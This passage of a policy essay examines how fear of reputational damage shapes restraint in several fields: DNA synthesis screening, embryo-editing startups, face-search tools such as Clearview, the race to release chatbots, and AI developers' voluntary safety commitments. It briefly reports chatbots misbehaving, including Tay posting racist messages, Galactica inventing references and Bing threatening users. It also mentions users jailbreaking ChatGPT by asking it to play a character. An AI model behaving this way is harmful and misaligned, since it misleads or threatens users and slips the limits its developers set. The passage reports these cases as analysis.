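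Few of these suppliers seem to have rejected the norm. Zakaria and colleagues attribute the lack of screening to its cost, unclear rules and, in many countries, the absence of any policy. In interviews across 15 African countries, researchers said their suppliers did little or no screening. Suppliers have no reputation for screening to lose if their customers and government have never raised the subject.

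Such a supplier also benefits from other suppliers' care. It can charge less, deliver sooner and ask fewer questions, while companies that screen pay for protection that everybody shares. Zakaria and colleagues call this a classic free-rider problem. The protection is also a weak-link good, as described earlier, because a person with bad intentions needs only one careless supplier.

Access to American buyers has led some companies to screen even though their home countries don't require it. Mehta and Hopkins note that China has no national screening policy, yet two of its major suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, belong to the IGSC. They think US funding conditions encourage foreign companies to screen because Americans buy roughly 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA.

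Belonging to the consortium does not guarantee that a company's screening works. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) says that companies had to demonstrate their ability to screen when they joined, but never had to do so again. Zakaria and colleagues report that in one audit, 36 of 38 suppliers sent out material that screening should have stopped. These included 12 of the 13 IGSC members tested and 24 of the 25 other companies. Thirteen members are too few to detect a small difference, but the audit gives no sign that members were much safer.

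The members may have been sincere but had inadequate systems. Even so, the result shows a limit of reputational norms. Fear of criticism gives a company a strong reason to join the IGSC, which outsiders can see, but less reason to screen well, which they can't. A total without company names doesn't help customers avoid the careless ones either.

### Governments start to require screening

The United States is now making screening a condition of research money. In 2024 the Biden administration told federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from suppliers that screened. President Trump's order of May 2025 called for a replacement within 90 days, and the White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and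 the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The policy takes effect in stages and will be fully in force in October 2027.

The new policy addresses the weakness the audit exposed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will set the standards and test both the screening software and the suppliers, which previously vouched for themselves. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would have enough money to do so much work so quickly.

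Like the 1976 guidelines, the policy does not cover private buyers. An estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A supplier that sells to both federally funded and private buyers may well screen everyone because that is simpler, but one that sells only to private buyers still has little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, are meant to close this gap, but neither has become law.

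In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders, whoever the customer is. Mehta and Hopkins report that companies could face fines of up to 5% of their annual worldwide revenue, and that the EU is expected to adopt the law in 2027. For now, European suppliers have no EU-wide duty to screen. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in 2024.

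Twist and Ginkgo, two of the best-known American suppliers, have endorsed bills that would make screening a legal requirement. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) records a similar appeal in June by scientists, security experts and former White House officials. The companies' support suggests that shared fear of reputational damage had not persuaded enough of their competitors to screen, though it may also reflect self-interest, since companies that already pay for screening would benefit if their rivals had to pay too. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large companies can absorb the cost of new rules more easily than small ones. AEI takes the more hopeful view that uniform standards would prevent big companies from bending the rules in their own favour.

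### A gene-therapy company foresees an outcry

Embryo editing is a useful second case because people in the exposed industry wrote about their fear of reputational damage before anything had gone wrong. Gene editing changes DNA inside living cells, usually with a tool called CRISPR that cuts the DNA at a chosen place. Most treatments edit cells that a patient doesn't pass on, such as those in the blood or liver. Editing an embryo can alter every cell of the future child, including the eggs or sperm, so the child's descendants may inherit the change. Biologists call this *heritable* or *germline* editing.

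In March 2015 Edward Lanphier and four colleagues published a comment in *Nature* urging scientists not to edit human embryos. Lanphier ran Sangamo BioSciences, a company developing non-heritable gene-editing treatments, and chaired the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, a trade body for such companies. He and his colleagues argued that heritable editing was dangerous and ethically unacceptable, and warned that a public outcry over it could hinder non-heritable treatments.

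The comment plainly expresses a reputational fear. Sangamo had no plans to edit embryos, but it worried that legislators and the public wouldn't distinguish embryo editing from its own use of the same technology. It could therefore only lose if somebody else edited embryos. The comment's ethical objections may have been just as sincere, and they supported the same conclusion as the company's interest.

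### He Jiankui's breach

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court later found him guilty of illegal medical practice and sentenced him to three years in prison.

He Jiankui did not share the risk that worried Lanphier. A ban on gene therapy would have hurt companies like Sangamo far more than it hurt him, and he stood to gain fame if the world accepted his work. He evidently misjudged how other scientists would react, since he presented the work at an international conference. His case resembles the unilateralist's curse more than a commercial race, because many laboratories had the tools and only one person with an unusually favourable opinion of the idea had to try it.

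The outcry came, but it did not stop the treatments that Lanphier wanted to protect. In 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration approved Casgevy, a treatment for sickle cell disease and the first based on CRISPR. Doctors in Philadelphia later used a custom-made version of CRISPR to treat a baby born in 2024 with a rare and potentially fatal disorder. The scandal may still have delayed some approvals or investments, but regulators clearly distinguished heritable editing from other gene editing. He Jiankui's punishment and the condemnation from other scientists may have helped them do so.

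No company publicly followed He for almost seven years. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who worked on embryo editing at a university in Oregon, told Undark that he had seen no sign of anyone wanting to take it into clinics until several companies appeared in 2025 (*Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*, 2026). Fear of sharing He's disgrace could explain the gap, but so could his prison sentence, the state of the technology, and American law. For about a decade, Congress has used its annual spending bills to bar the FDA from considering any study in which doctors would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, which makes such a pregnancy effectively illegal in the United States.

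Patents also let private institutions limit how gene-editing tools are used. The Broad Institute, a Massachusetts research centre whose scientists developed two of the most precise versions of CRISPR, told Undark that its written licences forbid any use for heritable editing. A startup that wants to use those tools commercially therefore needs permission from an institution with a reputation to protect.

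### The startups of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine joined two scientific societies in calling for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing. One of the societies, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, pointed out in its *Call for a 10 year moratorium* (2025) that couples at risk of passing on a severe disease can already test their embryos or use donated eggs or sperm, and said that CRISPR was still far from perfect.

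A scandal that made regulators wary of all gene editing would threaten the trade body's members much more than competition from embryo editing would. Gene therapies often cost millions of dollars per patient, whereas Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded an embryo-editing company, estimated in 2024 that editing an embryo might cost as little as a few thousand. But very few couples need embryo editing to avoid passing on a disease, so the members would have little business to protect by keeping it out.

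The moratorium had no force, and that summer a company became the first to announce openly that it would try to create gene-edited babies. Cathy Tie, one of its founders, told NPR (2025) that she wanted to do it "in the light, with transparency". She named the company Manhattan Project, after the programme that built the atomic bomb. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Q&A*, its goal was to turn embryo editing into a trillion-dollar business. The company soon changed its name to Manhattan Genomics, and it closed in March 2026. Tie blamed a conflict between its founders.

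Tie immediately started another company, Origin Genomics, in New York. In its launch statement, the company said it would work only in the United States, under independent ethical oversight, on severe inherited diseases. The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, is sceptical. Its *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* (2026) reports that Tie hopes to get around the federal restrictions by using the "Right to Try" laws that several states have passed.

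Two other companies have different plans. Preventive, which Harrington co-founded, says it aims to find out whether editing can safely correct devastating genetic conditions. Its investors include Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, and its advisers include a co-inventor of a precise form of CRISPR. Undark cites a report that Preventive has considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Bootstrap Bio emphasizes intelligence and has talked of running trials on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated economic zone in Honduras.

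By early December 2026 none of these companies had announced a pregnancy. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reported that in late September Origin Genomics was still testing its technology on cells and hoping to show that the benefits outweighed the risks. Among the technology's opponents, Smith and Hunt (2026) argued in August, in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, for at least ten more years of restraint.

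The startups arrived within months of one another, probably because they were all responding to the same changes. Editing tools had become more precise, rich investors had taken an interest, and the Trump administration favoured both deregulation and fertility treatment. A chain reaction like the one in the heater example is less likely, because none of the companies had anything to sell, so one that stayed out wouldn't have lost customers to the others.

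### Who pays, and what holds them back

The two norms differ in almost every respect that matters to the theory.

| | DNA screening | Embryo editing |
|---|---|---|
| **Who suffers if it goes wrong** | Anyone an epidemic reaches; every DNA supplier | The child and later generations; gene-therapy companies |
| **What the breaker gains** | Lower costs and faster delivery | A new market, and fame |
| **What the breaker has at stake** | A business in the same industry | One unproven product, or a scientific career |
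| **Can outsiders see the breach?** | Rarely, unless someone tests the company | Usually, once there is a pregnancy or an announcement |

New restrictions would affect a careless DNA supplier along with the rest of its industry. But the breach is hard to see and an attack may never happen, so the supplier can expect to escape the consequences. An embryo-editing startup has no gene therapies to lose. Like some other newcomers, it is also judgment-proof, with too little money to compensate a family for lifelong harm. It still has some reason to protect its reputation, because parents must trust it with a future child and a single sick baby would probably put it out of business. Tie's promises about transparency and ethical oversight make commercial sense for that reason alone.

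From May 2025 to November 2026, the Biden administration's funding rule on DNA screening was in doubt and nothing had replaced it. If the rule had been companies' only reason to screen, they should have begun to stop, but AEI reported in February 2026 that many major suppliers were still screening voluntarily. This suggests that the largest companies didn't need a law in force to make them screen. The evidence is weak, though, because they had good reason to expect a new rule, and dismantling a system for 18 months may not have been worth the trouble.

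The embryo-editing startups' own plans are the best evidence that the law is their main restraint. They have considered Honduras and the United Arab Emirates and looked for help in state laws, and Manhattan Genomics lobbied to change the paragraph in the spending bill. Companies would be unlikely to take these steps if disapproval were the main obstacle, because they would face it abroad too. The legal restriction is also fragile because Congress has to renew it every year.

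Established gene-therapy companies have far more money and expertise than the startups and could also pursue embryo editing abroad, but they have asked for a moratorium instead. Fear for their reputation would explain this, but so would sincere opposition to embryo editing or the tiny medical market for it. Seven years after He's announcement, they were still giving much the same warning as Lanphier, although the damage he predicted had been hard to find.

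Some of the apparent agreement among scientists may be pluralistic ignorance, a shared mistake about what others think. A column republished by the Center for Genetics and Society describes researchers who secretly think the field should be less strict about editing embryos but are too timid to say so, partly because they remember what happened to He Jiankui. The column's evidence is anecdotal. If such researchers are common, one respected scientist who spoke up could quickly weaken the norm, even if the law and the technology stayed the same.

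### Does restraint delay useful medicine?

Some people who favour embryo editing think the restraint harms the patients it is supposed to protect. One investor quoted in the same column said it was "more humane to cure the disease earlier vs later". Editing an embryo could reach organs that are hard to treat in an adult, and could also spare later generations of the family from the disease.

Most couples already have an alternative. They can create several embryos by in vitro fertilization, test them, and implant one without the disease. Testing can't help if every embryo will inherit the disease, as when both parents have two faulty copies of the same gene. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, described by Undark, estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States fall into this category, or less than one in 300,000. The number is larger elsewhere. As many as 200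 couples in India would be certain to pass on the blood disorder beta thalassemia, as would possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa with sickle cell disease.

Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, would start with these couples. If editing proved safe, she would consider offering it to older women who produce only a few embryos and might otherwise need many rounds of treatment. This would help more people, but with current methods doctors must edit an embryo before they can test it, so they would have to edit healthy embryos along with affected ones.

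Others in the field think disease is the wrong reason to edit embryos. Max Berry, a biologist and company founder, told a conference in Berkeley in 2025 that editing for disease had no real benefit and that people wanted a taller or smarter baby. If he is right about demand, a company that needs a large market will have to sell enhancement, the use most likely to provoke an outcry. Such a company could not count on public support. In 2020 the Pew Research Center found that majorities in all 20 countries it surveyed supported using gene editing to treat a baby's serious disease, but in 16 of them a majority also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology.

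Safety is the stronger argument for waiting. CRISPR sometimes edits only some of an embryo's cells, or edits them in different ways. Doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so an embryo can pass while other cells carry a harmful change. If a tenth of an embryo's cells have a faulty edit and doctors test five at random, there is a 59% chance that all five will look normal. Berry said a well-funded group could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months, but the three organizations behind the moratorium think the necessary research will take much more than a decade.

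A moratorium on pregnancies still lets scientists do much of that research. In June 2026 a team at Columbia University released results from editing human embryos with one of the newer tools. According to Scientific American, the team said it was too early to use the method in patients, and an outside engineer said the work didn't show that the method was safe. Knoepfler (2026) responded to the same results in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* by calling for a temporary moratorium. While the method remains unsafe, patients lose very little from a ban on using it. They will lose more if the research succeeds, and by then the companies that asked for ten years may still have reputational reasons to want longer.

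## What happened when one company released AI that larger ones had held back?

DNA suppliers eventually put their precautions in writing, but two norms among large technology companies stayed unwritten. Google and Facebook each built software that could name a stranger from a photograph, and neither released it. Google also kept its best chatbot from the general public. In both cases, a much smaller company then released something similar. Google announced a rival chatbot within ten weeks of the smaller company's release. But nine years after the face search release, neither Google nor Facebook is known to have released a tool that can name any passer-by.

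### Face search before Clearview

Face-recognition software converts a picture of a face into a list of numbers describing its shape. Two pictures of one person produce similar lists, so the software can search a collection of photographs for that person. Sorting the holiday pictures on someone's phone this way reveals little, but searching billions of pictures from the internet can reveal a stranger's name, friends, religion and politics.

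In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said the company had built technology that could identify strangers by their faces but had withheld it because people might badly misuse it. In 2017 Facebook engineers tested a hat-mounted phone that announced the names of people in view. SiliconANGLE (2023) adds that Microsoft, IBM, Apple and Amazon also had face-recognition projects, though these may not have involved naming strangers.

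Kashmir Hill, the New York Times reporter who exposed Clearview AI, told an audience at Harvard that technology companies "had all agreed" nobody should build an app to identify strangers, according to Harvard Gazette's *How facial-recognition app poses threat to privacy, civil liberties* (2023). No written agreement is publicly known, so she probably meant an unspoken one. Her book, in a passage quoted in C4DT's *Book Review*, says Google and Facebook considered the tool "too taboo to release to the world".

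They also had a legal reason to hold back. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get people's written consent before collecting their face data. A company owes $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. Yet Facebook used face recognition for years to suggest the names of users' friends in photographs, and it eventually paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under that law. Facebook took this legal risk to identify friends but not strangers, which suggests that the law wasn't its only concern. It may have feared an outcry, or its managers may have thought a tool for identifying strangers was wrong.

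### Clearview sells the tool to police

Clearview, a New York start-up, launched its app in 2017. The company copied photographs from social media and other websites without asking anyone, and by 2023 it had about 30 billion. Hill called this "an ethical breakthrough, not a technological one", since larger companies could have done the same. Clearview had no popular service that might lose users in a scandal.

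Clearview's founders worried about how people would react. Hill (2021), in *Clearview AI scraped the internet to build a facial-recognition tool*, reports that few people outside law enforcement knew the company existed, partly because police avoid revealing new methods to criminals. Secrecy protected Clearview from public disapproval for more than two years. After Hill's exposé in January 2020, Facebook, LinkedIn, Venmo and Google sent it letters demanding that it stop taking their users' pictures. The letters let large companies oppose Clearview's breach of the norm without breaking it themselves, but Clearview kept its database.

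The courts had more effect. In May 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union and accepted a permanent ban on giving private parties access to its database unless it complied with the Illinois law. Its customers had included private companies, but since then they have been government agencies and their contractors.

European regulators have found it harder to penalize a company based abroad. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reports that Britain's privacy regulator fined Clearview more than £7.5 million in 2022, but a tribunal ruled the following year that the regulator had no jurisdiction. A higher tribunal partly sided with the regulator in 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge in October 2026. The order that came with the fine may matter more than the fine itself. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI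 spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports Clearview's argument that having to delete data could end its business. Regulators in France, Italy and Greece each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024.

Clearview was also close to judgment-proof, meaning it had too little money to pay a large judgment. Judge Hamilton's opinion in *In re Clearview AI* (2026) describes a class action on behalf of everyone in the United States whose face was in the database. The mediator found that the company couldn't pay "any judgment in the tens, never mind the hundreds, of millions of dollars". If a million people in Illinois had each won $1,000, Clearview would have owed $1 billion, more than four times its estimated value of $225 million in January 2024.

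The two sides therefore agreed that the victims would receive the equivalent of a 23% stake in Clearview. Two victims objected that their compensation would depend on Clearview expanding the business they had complained about. The appeals court did not think this made the settlement unfair, but threw it out in July 2026 because nobody had separately represented people from states with weaker laws.

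The lawsuits still hurt Clearview. According to a court memo quoted by Biometric Update, investors' money and government contracts "had dried up during the litigation". The government's interest has since revived, and Tim Cushing, a writer for the technology blog Techdirt, reported in July 2026 that the US immigration agency was spending money on Clearview.

Other small companies offer similar searches. PimEyes, which had 2.8 billion faces in its database in 2023, sells them to anyone for about $30 a month. Hill also mentions several copycats, but PimEyes probably wasn't one, because two Polish programmers started it in 2017, long before the public had heard of Clearview. This looks more like the unilateralist's curse than a chain reaction, since many people had the skills to build such a tool and a few of them had no objection to doing so. A large company's restraint doesn't stop strangers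 from using PimEyes to identify people.

### Why large companies were wary of chatbots

Microsoft was badly embarrassed by Tay, a chatbot it put on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users coaxed it into posting racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. On 15 November 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, released Galactica, a system for writing about science. Researchers quickly showed that it produced convincing nonsense with invented references, and Meta took the public version down after three days.

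Google had announced a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021 but let the public try it only through an app with a few narrow tasks, such as brainstorming on a chosen subject. Meta, however, had opened its chatbot, BlenderBot 3, to American adults in August 2022, so the norm against releasing chatbots was looser than the one against face search. Some of the apparent restraint may also have been a lack of products people wanted to use.

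### From ChatGPT to Bard

OpenAI, then a start-up of a few hundred people, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Five days later, James Manyika, a senior Google executive, spoke publicly of an "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" in AI, as Robison (2022) reported in *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating*. By then a million people had signed up for ChatGPT.

At a staff meeting that month, Google employees asked their leaders whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, answered that Google faced much more "reputational risk" from wrong information and was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. Gizmodo reports that the leaders worried a chatbot's mistakes would damage people's trust in Google's other products. Sundar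 Pichai, Google's chief executive, also said at the meeting that the company had to be "bold and responsible".

OpenAI could be franker than Google about its product's faults. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that it would be "a mistake" to rely on ChatGPT "for anything important right now" (Newsio, 2022). Google could have attached the same warning to a chatbot, but this would have been awkward for a company whose search engine people consult about their health and money.

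Google's public caution lasted about two months after that meeting.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 23 January 2023 | Microsoft announces a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI |
| 6 February | Google announces Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, and gives it to selected testers |
| 7 February | Microsoft launches a version of its Bing search engine with an OpenAI chatbot |
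| 8 February | Journalists report an error in Bard's advertisement, and Alphabet's shares fall |
| 17 February | Microsoft limits the length of Bing conversations after the chatbot makes threats and declares its love for a reporter |
| 21 March | Google opens Bard to the public in the United States and Britain |

In the advertisement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside our solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value that day. Its shares fell 7.7% while the Nasdaq index fell 1.7%, so the abnormal return, the measure used in the event studies described earlier, was roughly −6%.

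Google's fall does not necessarily prove that its leaders were right about their exposure. Investors were probably worried less about the advertisement's error on the history of astronomy than about Google falling behind, which the advertisement seemed to confirm. Microsoft's demonstration of Bing also contained errors, including wrong figures from a company's accounts, and Microsoft suffered no comparable fall. If so, investors were punishing Google for being late as well as careless, which would have pushed it to release more. Mollman (2023) reports that Google's own employees, after a demonstration the article calls "demoralizing", pressed Pichai in March to explain his plans for AI and search.

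### Was Google protecting its reputation?

Google's leaders blamed reputational risk when employees suspected them of having missed an opportunity. Their account needs checking, because caution is a more flattering explanation than being late. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a similar explanation in January 2023, when he said that Google and Meta both had a lot to lose from systems that made things up. He also had a reason to say so, because he was arguing that OpenAI had no great technical lead.

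Google may have been protecting its income rather than its reputation. Search advertising brought in about $162 billion of Alphabet's $283 billion revenue in 2022, and a chatbot that gives one answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links. Chatbots were also expensive to run. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, told Reuters that an exchange with one probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search.

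Google's handling of its image generator helps to separate concern for its reputation from fear of losing search advertising income. In May 2022 Google announced Imagen, which makes pictures from written descriptions, but refused to release it, citing possible misuse and social bias. Imagen was little threat to search advertising, so fear of losing that income can't explain the decision. In August 2022 the start-up Stability AI let anyone download a similar system, Stable Diffusion. Google took more than a year after that to offer image generation to the general public, but only ten weeks to announce an answer to ChatGPT. This suggests that Google held back its AI mainly out of concern for its reputation, and that it changed course because ChatGPT threatened search.

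A simpler possibility is that LaMDA wasn't good enough. Hennessy said in February 2023 that Google had hesitated because it didn't think the chatbot was ready to be a product. This is hard to distinguish from reputational fear, since a chatbot that invented facts would have damaged Google's reputation. But Google can't have solved that problem in ten weeks, and Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, so Google evidently released a chatbot that still fell short of its earlier standard.

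Internal bureaucracy also slowed Google down. Two of the engineers behind LaMDA, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left in 2021 after the company declined to release their chatbot. In January 2023, the New York Times reported that Google was speeding up its ethical reviews and would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted when releasing AI. If managers could shorten the reviews within weeks of ChatGPT's success, they could presumably have done so earlier, so the reviews seem to have been more a result of Google's caution than a cause of it.

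Google acted before it had lost much business. Its search revenue rose by about 8% in 2023, so it was responding to an expected loss that didn't arrive that year. In the heater model, a company follows when rivals take its customers. Google's response suggests that expecting to lose them can be enough when the business at stake is large.

Microsoft, which had made the chatbot Tay, was one of the first large companies to follow OpenAI. It had a tiny share of the search market, so it had less to protect than Google, and it told investors that each additional percentage point of search advertising would be worth $2 billion a year. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance.

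### Is gradual release a safety practice?

OpenAI argued in February 2023 that releasing gradually more powerful systems was safer than keeping them secret and then releasing a very powerful one. Gradual release would give people, companies and governments time to adapt, and OpenAI would learn about problems its testers hadn't imagined. On this view, Google's restraint only delayed this learning, and the public was safer discovering a chatbot's faults in 2022 than discovering a more capable system's faults later.

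Releasing an AI system to the public can help a company find and fix its flaws. Users found within days that they could talk ChatGPT out of its restrictions by asking it to play a character, and OpenAI could then work on the problem. Bing's threats to users alarmed people but did little lasting harm, and Microsoft limited the conversations within ten days of the launch. But a company learns this way only about harms that appear quickly and that it can trace to its product. This method is also unsuitable for a system whose first serious failure could be irreversible.

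A company can choose how big a step each release is, but it cannot control how rivals respond. If each release makes competitors hurry, the public may get less time to adapt than if nobody had released anything. When OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, in March 2023, it warned in its safety report that such a race could lower safety standards and spread bad norms. Forecasters it consulted predicted that waiting another six months would slow the race. OpenAI had already spent about six months making the model safer, and released it without the further delay.

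Anthropic, another start-up, had acted on the same worry. It had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022, but used it for safety research and didn't release it until March 2023. It later explained that by then the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed. Anthropic was young and had little reputation to lose, so if its account is accurate, fear of reputational damage doesn't explain why it held back. Much like a heater company that follows its rivals, it released Claude because holding back no longer prevented much.

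### Why the norm against face search lasted longer

Clearview took almost no business from Google, which wasn't competing for the same police contracts. Clearview's estimated value in January 2024 equaled about seven hours of Alphabet's 2022 revenue. ChatGPT, however, threatened Google's main business. For Google, even a 5% chance of losing a tenth of its search revenue would have meant an expected loss of about $800 million a year, more than three times Clearview's estimated value.

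Rivals could also see the gains from breaking the norm more easily with ChatGPT than with Clearview. Clearview operated in secret until 2020, and its exposure was followed mostly by lawsuits. Anyone could try ChatGPT, and analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

The law also treated the two products differently. No statute set damages for a chatbot's false answers, but a 2008 Illinois law set them for unauthorized face scans. EFF, a digital-rights group, credits that law with effectively curbing face recognition in the state. Such a law frightens rich companies more than poor ones. Google paid $100 million to settle a claim under the Illinois law, and Apple faces one that could cost it up to $32.5 billion, according to *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026). Clearview did far more than either company to expose strangers'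 identities, but it couldn't have paid even as much as Google did.

Fear of losing customers should have made companies more hesitant to release chatbots than face search, because a chatbot's errors mislead its own users, while face search mostly harms people who aren't customers. Yet the norm against face search lasted longer, so the law and the lack of competition for Google's customers probably mattered more than customers' disapproval. The two cases differ in too many ways to show how much each factor contributed, but Meta's recent plans offer another clue.

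### Face recognition in Meta's glasses

Meta considered adding face recognition to its smart glasses in 2021 but decided against it because of technical difficulties and ethical concerns. The same year, it shut down the feature that named friends in Facebook photographs. By early 2025 it was working on the idea again, now called Name Tag, according to a New York Times article that the Oman Observer republished as *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (2026). The glasses had become an unexpected success, with more than 7 million sold in 2025, and competitors such as OpenAI were planning their own devices. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted face recognition to set the glasses apart.

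An internal Meta memo from May 2025 is unusually direct evidence of reputational fear. It recommended launching a feature during political turmoil, when groups that managers expected to attack Meta "would have their resources focused on other concerns".

The plan is narrower than Clearview's product, since people familiar with the plan said users could not look up everyone they met. One option was to recognize only people the wearer already knew through Meta's services. Another was to include anyone with a public account on a site such as Instagram, which would cover many strangers.

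In April 2026, more than 70 advocacy groups demanded that Meta abandon the feature. A spokesperson replied, in a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that "our competitors offer this type of face-recognition product, we do not". The spokesperson was defending Meta's restraint, but Meta could just as easily cite its competitors' products to justify releasing its own.

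In June, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* revealed that Meta had already put much of the software needed for face recognition into its app, which was on more than 50 million phones, though the feature was switched off. Meta removed nearly all of the code a day after the report but did not tell WIRED whether it had already planned to. A spokesman called the feature purely exploratory, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026). In August, Cox's *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (2026) reported on a new Meta patent for recognizing people and compiling video highlights of an evening, though companies patent many things they never sell.

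Meta's interest in face recognition revived after its glasses began to sell, which suggests that commercial demand can weaken even a long-standing norm. But the legal risk may have been shrinking too. Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that experts expect one appeal ruling to reduce settlements under the state's biometric law. Meta still has more reason than most companies to be careful, because it paid $2 billion to settle claims in Illinois and Texas over the face-recognition feature it shut down in 2021.

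## Have AI developers kept their written safety commitments?

Google and Facebook never wrote down their norms against releasing chatbots and face search, so nobody could say exactly when a company had broken one. Since 2023 AI developers have published many of their safety promises as voluntary commitments. Publishing a promise puts a company's reputation at greater risk, because journalists and researchers can compare the promise with what the company does. Developers have kept many of the less demanding promises, sometimes late. By mid-2026 four of the largest developers had weakened what was probably the most demanding one, a promise to stop work on a model they couldn't make safe enough.

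### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight promises to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined the following July. They promised to have both their own staff and outside testers check their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and to share what they learned with governments and each other. They also promised to protect their models' *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy, and to reward outsiders who found security flaws. The other promises were to label AI-generated pictures and sound, publish reports on their models' abilities and limits, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

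The July promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that stayed behind the leaders had arguably promised very little. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. The White House set up no system to check whether companies kept either set of promises.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made more specific promises to the British and South Korean governments. The companies included xAI, Mistral and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), none of which had signed the White House list. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, defining what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. If it couldn't, it would not develop or release the model. The heater companies' norm amounts to the same promise, but they never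 wrote it down.

### Scores for the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from their wording. For example, the promise to study harms to society became four indicators, including whether the company took steps to protect children. A company earned a point for each indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

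The 16 companies averaged 53%, or about 16 points out of 30. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six highest-scoring companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers that works on safety. Companies that signed early also tended to score higher, but they had had more time to meet their commitments. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

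Companies scored lowest on guarding model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Weight security matters because a thief with a copy of the weights can remove most of the other safeguards. But a company with excellent security may keep the details private to avoid helping thieves, and some of the 16 mostly use models that other companies built. The scores also partly measure openness, because only the promise to publish reports required companies to disclose anything.

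The study also can't show whether a company did anything because of its promise. OpenAI, for example, had delayed GPT-4 to make it safer before making any promises to the White House. Apple has one of the most valuable brands, so its score doesn't fit well with the idea that the companies with the most to lose try hardest to look responsible. But Apple is secretive, so it may have done more than it published.

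### What a safety framework contains

Most frameworks specify which safeguards a model needs if it has a given dangerous ability. Under Anthropic's, for instance, if a model could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, the company must filter out dangerous requests and guard the model against theft. A thorough framework also states how much risk the company will accept, who decides whether to release a model, and who checks that decision.

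In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

These low scores reflect what the companies had promised, not whether they kept their word, so a company could score 8% and keep every promise it made. The scoring also involved judgment, and Stelling and her co-authors recorded whether a promise was present, not how good it was. The standard was demanding, since nuclear operators have had decades to develop their practices. But a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, which suggests that most could have promised far more without inventing new practices.

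The frameworks were especially weak where a precise promise would have limited the company's freedom. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development. Vague wording also weakens the fear of reputational damage, because critics will struggle to prove that a company broke a promise to pause when appropriate.

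### Safety reports that arrived late

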